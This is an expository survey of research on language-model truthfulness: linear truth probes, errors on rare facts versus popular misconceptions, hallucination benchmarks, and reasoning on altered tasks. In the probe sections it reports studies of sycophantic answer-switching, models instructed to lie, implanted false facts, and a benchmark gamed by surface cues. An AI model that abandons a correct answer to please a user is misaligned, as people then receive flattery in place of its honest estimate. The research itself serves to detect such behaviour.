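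On school science questions, one probe for Llama 2 7B gave an average probability of 0.78 to claims supported by their premises, 0.24 to claims contradicted by them, and 0.50 to claims without premises. The probe was trained only on claims without premises, so its direction responded to a kind of evidence that was absent from its training data. But for many such probes, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters changed the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context changed truth directions more than random context did in most cases, though random context also had some effect.

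Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for a premise along the truth direction, towards "false". In Llama 2 13B, this took up to about ten percentage points off the probability of the claims that the premise supported. The network therefore seems to use this direction, at least partly, when it draws inferences from the preceding text.

### Different types of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction (such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor), and ethics. Probes for any one type transferred well to the other four.

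These probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of dishonest answer. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe for one type of truth picks up a mixture of them.

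This helps to explain why earlier studies found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so most of the angle between two probes came from dimensions that hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf w_A,\mathbf w_B)=\frac{\mathbf w_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf w_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf w_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf w_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf w_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf w_B}},$$

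where $\mathbf w_A$ and $\mathbf w_B$ are the two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well.

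A direction that detects truth in many settings doesn't necessarily control what the model writes. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one type of data raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. Neither had much effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer.

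### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A model may have no information about whether a claim about an obscure town is true. In principle, a probe could show this with a score near 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence.

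Their alternative combines three probes: one for true statements, one for false ones, and one for those that are neither. It uses every token instead of only the last. Across 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, it transferred between cities, medicines and word definitions better than the other methods. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, which suggests that the models don't treat a lack of support for a claim as evidence against it.

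But the invented names may be unusual strings of letters, and the third probe might be detecting that rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they need to check the result on more natural examples. Real but little-known towns would be a good test, if researchers could establish which ones the model had never learned about.

### Rival readings of a successful probe

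Suppose a probe works on cities, animals and chemistry, with and without negation. It may still be tracking something that usually goes with truth.

**Likely wording.** For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. A probe that tracked probable text would therefore get negated statements backwards. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in early layers but not in the middle ones, so likely wording can't explain the successful probes in the middle layers.

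A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what most text says. Testing it on negated statements doesn't separate the two, since most text also implies that Paris isn't in Australia. The right test is to train a probe on undisputed facts and then try it on popular errors. Haller and colleagues separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, but they trained their probes on the same dataset, so the probes could have learned its peculiarities. Neither they nor Bao, Poulis, Ying and their colleagues tested popular errors with a probe trained on undisputed facts.

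When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models, an ordinary truth probe classified most of those facts as true. A probe can therefore reveal what a model has absorbed, which is only as accurate as the text it learned from. Bao and colleagues similarly expect truth probes to capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

A linear probe meant to find truth might instead find what a speaker believes. A story in which a character is mistaken separates the two. Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran that test, and Schouten and colleagues report that linear probes could read both the character's belief and the real situation, so a model can represent both. The risk of finding the wrong one is greatest when the probe is trained without labels. According to Schouten and colleagues, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that unsupervised methods fail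 when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the statements.

The prompt about a dishonest person tests a similar possibility, that a probe tracks what the user expects. Because true statements count as lies here, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and one for expected answers near 1. The score of about 0.55 fits neither. The probe that succeeded on all the datasets can't be tracking literal truth alone, because it had to classify true statements as lies on this dataset.

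To rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting familiarity rather than truth, researchers need unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods. Negation provides some unfamiliar truths, since hardly anyone writes that Paris isn't in Australia. Statements about invented towns provide another partial test, because a familiarity probe should group them all with the false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead describe a probe that placed them within the confident ranges for both true and false. Haller and colleagues' tests with typos and translations show that a truth signal can depend on familiar wording, but not that it only tracks familiarity. Comparing obscure facts with famous errors would be a stronger test than any of these.

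### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe reads a model's own estimate, it should sometimes be right when the model's answer is wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their probes remained accurate when a prompt led models to give incorrect answers. The Gekhman probes described earlier sometimes identified a correct answer that the model never produced. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2023 study of disagreements between probes and models' answers, which found that the probes were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain.

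Bao and colleagues used disagreement to filter answers. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3 per cent were correct. A probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, of which 64.1 per cent were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 7 per cent of the correct answers and 35 per cent of the wrong ones, so it was a useful filter but missed most of the errors.

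A probe trained on correct labels can extract information that the network itself never uses as an estimate of truth, so the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the model "knew" the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

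Disagreement is also hard to interpret when a model changes its answer to please a user. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, first without context and then with a biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley, and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on such cases detected new ones almost perfectly. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of only 0.62 in the chat version of the 70B Llama model, compared with 0.74 in the base version.

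Ying and colleagues think that post-training makes a network represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood, which may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, so a model that was unsure of its first answer might reasonably change its estimate. In that case, a truth probe should not classify the new answer as a lie. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how often the model changes its answer for users with and without relevant expertise. A model that used the opinion as evidence would switch more often for experts, while one that simply agreed with users would switch for both.

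Studies that told models to lie have produced conflicting results. Unlike Burns and colleagues, Long and colleagues (2025) found that probes followed the answer a model was told to give instead of the truth, as Ying and colleagues report. The Burns and Long studies used different models and methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

Researchers can settle these disagreements only on questions whose answers they already know. Bao and colleagues, citing *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), describe the main challenge as finding signals that remain reliable on questions people can't check. A probe that tracked only what a careful person would accept would fit the labels on every question the researchers could answer correctly, as the evaluation simulator would.

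## Factual accuracy on rare facts and popular errors

Models often get factual questions wrong for one of two reasons. The training text may have contained too little about the subject, such as the record label of a little-known band, or it may have contained a wrong answer many times, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An overall accuracy score counts both kinds of error together, although more training text affects them very differently.

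### Counting the relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured coverage by counting, for each trivia question, the documents in a model's corpus that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they would count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is crude, since a document can mention both without saying that he was born there.

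Accuracy closely followed the number of relevant documents in the training corpus. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when the corpus had around 10 relevant documents, and over 55 per cent when it had around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, whatever the corpus contains. When they gave a model a paragraph containing the answer, it did no worse on the rarely covered questions. To test causation directly, they chose trivia questions with different amounts of coverage, deleted all the relevant documents from a web corpus, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch. Its accuracy on those questions fell, especially where there had been many documents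 to delete. This is much better evidence than the curve alone, although it comes from one fairly small model.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote roughly 14,000 questions from a database of facts and ranked them by views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure that doesn't require access to the corpus. Models did much better on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 16 per cent right, and a version of GPT-3 about thirty times as large got only 19 per cent. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, because a person's name can suggest their country.

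The missing-mass bound concerns facts that are absent from the corpus. These curves show that a model can also fail to learn facts that its corpus contains, even when they appear in ten different documents.

### How scale moves the curve

Larger models need fewer documents about a fact to reach a given accuracy, but in these early studies accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend lines and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match a strong system trained for the task on questions whose answers rarely appear in the training data.

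That estimate has proved a poor guide to what developers would achieve. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, suggested that Grok 4's size might explain its lead in factual accuracy at the time. According to Elon Musk, Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, less than 1/300,000 of the number in the projected BLOOM. Later models have answered far more hard factual questions than Grok 4's generation. The extrapolation assumed that developers would change only the size of the model, but they have also changed the data and the training.

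Later work on open corpora suggests that factual recall still depends on frequency in larger models. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared the output of Pythia models with how often related phrases from a question and its answer appear together in the training corpus. They tested translation, factual questions, general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and larger models did better on all four. As the models grew, their output followed the corpus frequencies more closely only on factual questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel output.

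This is expected for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and Izzo's counts for rare strings are consistent with it. Researchers outside the companies cannot plot such a curve for the strongest current models because the training data is private. For those models, the evidence comes from tests of specialised knowledge.

### Current models answering from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software and other fields. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The facts tested are specialised but were not chosen for their rarity, so the test is only a rough measure of how models perform on facts that appear rarely in their training data.

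Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Correct answers aren't in the denominator, so the rate is not the chance that an answer is false.

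Artificial Analysis (2026) published accuracy and hallucination rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from which the share of wrong answers follows by multiplication. For Fable 5.2, the current leader, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives accuracy and the net score, so the other figures here are approximate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
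|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Fable 5.2, newer questions | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |

Between Fable 5 and 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by 9 points, while wrong answers rose by less than 2 points as a share of all questions. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by failures, and Fable 5.1 had fewer failures as well as attempting more questions. About 26 per cent of Fable 5.1's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 13 per cent of Fable 5.2's.

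The improvement in Fable 5.2 is larger than it looks, because the newer version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about 66 per cent of the questions correctly. They give fewer right answers than Fable 5.2 but hardly any wrong ones, which may be preferable for a doctor or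 a lawyer.

This behaviour can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at their highest settings. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the change was in what the model did when it lacked the answer. Post-training can alter that without adding facts.

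Other measures with the same name can give very different figures, so a rate quoted without its definition is nearly useless. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 per cent in early copies of its launch post and 2 per cent a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. The gap between Astra's 2 per cent and its 51 per cent does not show that one of the testers made a mistake.

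Training on published test questions could also inflate such scores. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions from the newer test. The two sets of scores differed by 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Partial coverage can be worse than none

More coverage raises accuracy, but it can also make a model more willing to guess and so produce more wrong answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short questions about artworks and research papers. Some of the works and papers were real but obscure, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were invented. The questions used the same templates for both, so only the kind of item differed.

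Models hallucinated more about obscure titles than about invented ones, which they more often declined to answer questions about. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles have often left some trace in the training text, while invented titles have left no consistent trace. A few traces give a model a chance of guessing correctly, and the usual test scoring rewards guessing.

A model lacks knowledge of both invented subjects and obscure real ones, but it detects the lack only when the subject is invented. This limits what we can infer from tests that use imaginary people or towns. A model that declines to describe an invented painting may still make up details of a real one.

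GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with its reasoning mode on, particularly about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often with theirs on. It isn't clear what in their training accounts for the difference.

### Answers with web search

A model with search can find a page and read it correctly instead of recalling the fact. Without search, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini correctly answered only about one in five of the short questions in SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent on the same test for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. There is little room to improve on that score, because about 3 per cent of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

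Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results from a Google test that scores recall and search separately:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from 46 points to 11. But the two columns measure different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show exactly how much search helps on a given question.

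Long answers are much harder to get right than short ones. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and computer code. A second language model then asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. For law, research and medical guidelines, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose cited source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For code, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

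| Subject | Opus 4.5, memory | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, memory | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages mix shares of claims with shares of responses, so the individual rows are more informative. Search greatly reduced failures in research and medicine. It made Opus 4.5 slightly worse on code and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law. These models are from late 2025, and the newer models in the AA-Omniscience results would probably do better.

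Most of the remaining failures came from details rather than invented sources. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's bad references from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent of claims, but 51.6 per cent of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also suggest that a model can learn that a paper exists without learning what is in it, because the title appears on many websites while the detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself.

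HalluHard fails a true statement if its citation is wrong, and passes a popular error if the cited page repeats it. The test therefore provides much evidence about errors on rare facts but very little about popular errors. In a check of only ten responses, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9 per cent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent.

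A model's own mistakes can also become part of the text it continues. In these conversations, between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. Hallucination rates generally rose over the conversation in subjects that required citations, but fell for code, where the follow-up questions tended to become narrower.

Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In experiments by Mallen and colleagues, GPT-3 answered about 10 per cent of questions correctly from memory but incorrectly when given a retrieved passage. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, where the model could answer few questions correctly from memory.

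### How TruthfulQA targets popular errors

When an error is popular, a model may learn the wrong answer even if it has plenty of relevant text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed TruthfulQA to measure "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded most of the questions it answered correctly, which left 437. They then drew on that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

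The best model in the original study, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for humans. Any answer that made no false claim counted as truthful, including "I have no comment". Only 21 per cent of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the human answers. Counting non-answers as truthful raised GPT-3's score, but the choice of questions lowered it, because more than half of them had survived a filter that favoured ones GPT-3 got wrong.

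### Why larger models did worse

Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J scored 17 points lower than a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. Lin and colleagues suggested that a larger network fits its training text better, and so reproduces popular errors more reliably. A small model asked about knuckles might give a vague or irrelevant answer, which the scoring would count as truthful.

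Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version in which every model had to rank the same answers. To check whether odd wording was confusing the large models, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better, as usual. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The filter was designed around GPT-3, but the same pattern appeared in other model families.

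These checks support the imitation account but don't prove it for each question. Nobody had counted how often the competing answers appear in the models' training text, and some errors may have come from weak reasoning rather than imitation.

The trend doesn't hold for every model family. Meta's base Llama 2 models (2023) with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave truthful and informative answers to 33, 42 and 50 per cent of the questions. An automatic judge graded them, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the human ratings of GPT-3, but within the family the scores clearly rise with model size. A model that fits the text better also learns which contexts contain careful answers, as in the earlier example of encyclopaedias and forums. A larger model may be better both at producing the popular error and at predicting when a careful writer would reject it. Which effect is stronger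 probably depends on the prompt and the corpus.

### What raised the scores, and flaws in the test

Post-training raised scores considerably. The chat versions of the same three Llama 2 models scored 57, 62 and 64 per cent, a gain of 24 points for the smallest and 14 for the largest. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which used the multiple-choice version, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and reinforcement learning from human preferences raised its score to about 60 per cent. Post-training seems to have made the models more likely to give better answers that they could already produce.

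Search also helped. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to browse the web in 2021, answered 75 per cent of the questions truthfully and 54 per cent both truthfully and informatively. It sometimes quoted unreliable pages, so search did not solve the problem of choosing which sources to trust.

A model can score well on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without knowing the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could choose the correct option 79.6 per cent of the time without seeing the question, using only superficial features of the answers. A new version of the test, released in response, offers one true and one false answer to each question, which removes some of those clues.

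The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. A model that had never seen them could still raise its score by habitually answering "no", as Alpaca may have done. A near-perfect score from a 2026 model would therefore be weak evidence that it resists popular errors in general. A better test would mix private questions about misconceptions with surprising claims that are true, so that a model that habitually rejects claims would lose as many points as one that habitually accepts them.

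### What more text would change

Errors about rare facts and popular errors respond differently when a corpus grows while its sources stay the same. Suppose a rare fact appears on average 0.1 times in the original corpus, and the corpus also has 20 documents about a common misconception, drawn from a source in which 45 per cent of documents give the popular error and 40 per cent give the truth.

| Size of corpus | Rare fact appears at least once | Popular error outnumbers the truth |
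|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 60% |
| 10 times larger | 63% | 78% |
| 100 times larger | over 99.9% | 99% |

The first column of probabilities assumes mentions are independent, and the second column counts a tie as half. In a small sample, the true answer may be the most common by luck, even if the error is more popular overall. More text makes this less likely, so a model that always gives the most common answer becomes more reliably wrong.

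BLOOM reached 25 per cent accuracy on facts with about ten relevant documents, so appearing once is not enough for a model to learn a rare fact. More text of the same kind would help where coverage is thin but could make a popular error worse. Correcting a popular error means changing the mixture of sources or how the model weighs them. If 45 documents repeat the error and 40 give the right answer, six more correct documents would reverse the majority, while a thousand more from the original mixture would probably preserve it. Post-training can also suppress a popular error if the raters don't share it.

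New false claims combine the two problems. At first, there is little text about a faked photograph, and nearly all of it may come from people who believe the photograph is real. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots in August about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles on the claims.

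Because the error came after the correction was published, a complete absence of accurate text can't explain it. A reliable page was available to any system that searched for it. The system may have failed to search, missed the page, or given more weight to the pages that repeated the claim. Full Fact's check doesn't show which of these happened or how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the same model the correction alone, the correction among many false posts, and the false posts alone, and compare the answers.

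## Familiar skills on altered and unfamiliar tasks

When a model gives the wrong record label for a band, it may never have learned the right one. To test skill separately from knowledge, researchers take a task that models already do well and change its form, making sure the model still has everything it needs to solve it. For example, they might ask for a sum in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. Anybody who understands carrying can do the sum in either base, but nearly all the sums in a training corpus are in base 10.

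### Changing the rules of a task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests of this kind. They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of background conditions, such as the number base. Ordinary tests vary only $x$, but these tests change $w$ from its usual value. A model should do about as well under the new conditions if it has learned the general procedure, and worse if it has learned habits tied to the usual conditions.

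Their other tests included a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and chords for a guitar with altered tuning. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM 2 did consistently worse under the altered conditions. Accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to write code that drew objects upside down or rotated, the share of valid programs fell from 99 per cent to between 62 and 75 per cent. The models still mostly beat chance, and those that did better on a normal task usually did better on its altered version too, so part of the skill carried over.

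Such a fall may be due to poor generalisation, or the model may have misread or ignored the new conditions. Wu and colleagues checked for the second possibility with much easier questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task under the new conditions.

The altered task may also be harder in itself. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. Familiarity explains that ordering better than difficulty does. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

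### Altered rules in newer models

On one test of this type, the best recent model makes almost no errors. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, used analogies in a reordered alphabet. If the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, an example might turn "m q a" into "m q t" by replacing the last letter with the next one. The model then has to do the same to another string, so "q a t" becomes "q a z". In a harder version, the sequences use every second letter.

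| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version. The models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did far worse with altered alphabets than with the normal one. GPT-5.4 can hardly have such a gap, because its score with altered alphabets leaves so little room for improvement. The low scores are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't run the same problems in the normal alphabet, so GLM-5.3 might be weak at these analogies in any alphabet.

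For arithmetic, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, compared base 7 with base 10 in eight open reasoning models, giving each model 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. In base 7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 per cent of the problems, the highest proportion for any combination of base and operation. A model that converts to base 10 and back has more steps in which to make a mistake, although the problems themselves aren't obviously harder, since a number with the same digits is smaller in base 7 and the times table is shorter. The models were fairly small, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better.

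Knowledge of the world can also make a model less accurate. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about tables that contradict well-known facts. GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate with a false table as with a true one when it only had to read a single cell. With false tables, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on questions at the next level of difficulty and 19 points lower on the hardest. To answer from a false table, the model has to ignore knowledge at every step that would usually help it.

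The largest gap is in *EsoLang-Bench*, which tests models on obscure programming languages. The best of five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the five obscure languages was 11.2 per cent, even though the models had the full documentation and, in the run with that score, could correct their programs after seeing the errors. In these languages, they solved only problems from the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Giving them three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

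This is weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it looks, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Rarity also doesn't predict the scores very well. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has 2,028 projects labelled Brainfuck and only 86 labelled Befunge-98, yet GPT-5.4 solved 11.2 per cent of the problems in Befunge-98 and at most 6.2 per cent in Brainfuck. Testing models on a new language as convenient as Python but with unfamiliar syntax would separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

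### Famous puzzles made easy

Another way to rule out difficulty is to make the altered task easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon on the island maroon.

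| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The models often repeated steps from the solution to the famous version. To check that they could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on these. Accuracy rose from 50 to 59 per cent for o1 and from 75 to 80 per cent for o3. The resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore caused some of the errors. Some of them might have come from a reasonable guess that the user had mistyped the famous puzzle, since the new setting would prevent that guess too.

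Two other studies of models from the same period found similar falls. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), scores on subtly altered school problems often dropped by more than 60 per cent, even for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the accuracy of 11 models fell sharply on altered logic puzzles, though prompts for structured reasoning did help. These failures resemble the popular errors in TruthfulQA. The most common continuation of a text that looks like the chameleon puzzle is that puzzle's solution, and a model that relies on the overall resemblance can easily miss a change of one number.

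### When the right answer is improbable text

Next-token training gives a more specific reason to expect such errors. Suppose a model has to decode a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. There is only one right answer, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. But a model that estimates probabilities will in effect combine the evidence from the code, $x$, with how likely each possible message, $y$, is as a piece of text:

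$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

If the model decodes perfectly, $P(x\mid y)$ is zero for every wrong message and the second factor makes no difference. If its decoding is unreliable, the second factor can decide the answer. Suppose $P(x\mid y)$ is 20 times as high for the right message as for a wrong one, but the second factor, the message's probability as text, is 100 times as high for the wrong one. The model then favours the wrong message by 5 to 1.

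R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was correct on a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. Input probability usually mattered less than output probability, as one would expect from the argument.

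McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers was much higher but still depended on how probable the message was, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

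Reasoning did more to reduce the effect of task rarity. Earlier models were much worse at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first, whereas o1 was almost perfect at both. But o1 used far more tokens on the rare version, so that version still seems to have been harder for it. On a more difficult sorting test, in which every word began with "i", o1 did better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

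These results are from September 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is in current models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the effect by running a program, because a line of Python decodes an unfamiliar message as easily as a familiar one. That would improve the system's tools without changing what the network had learned from text.

### Facts learned in one direction

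The same training objective can leave a model unable to use a fact it has learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the models were then given the description, they assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

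The two sentences express the same fact, so this is surprising if we think of the model as storing a fact. The loss helps explain it. When the name comes first, training raises the probability of the description given the name, but nothing in that sentence trains the model to produce the name from the description. By Bayes' rule, one probability constrains the other, but the network's separate predictions don't have to be consistent.

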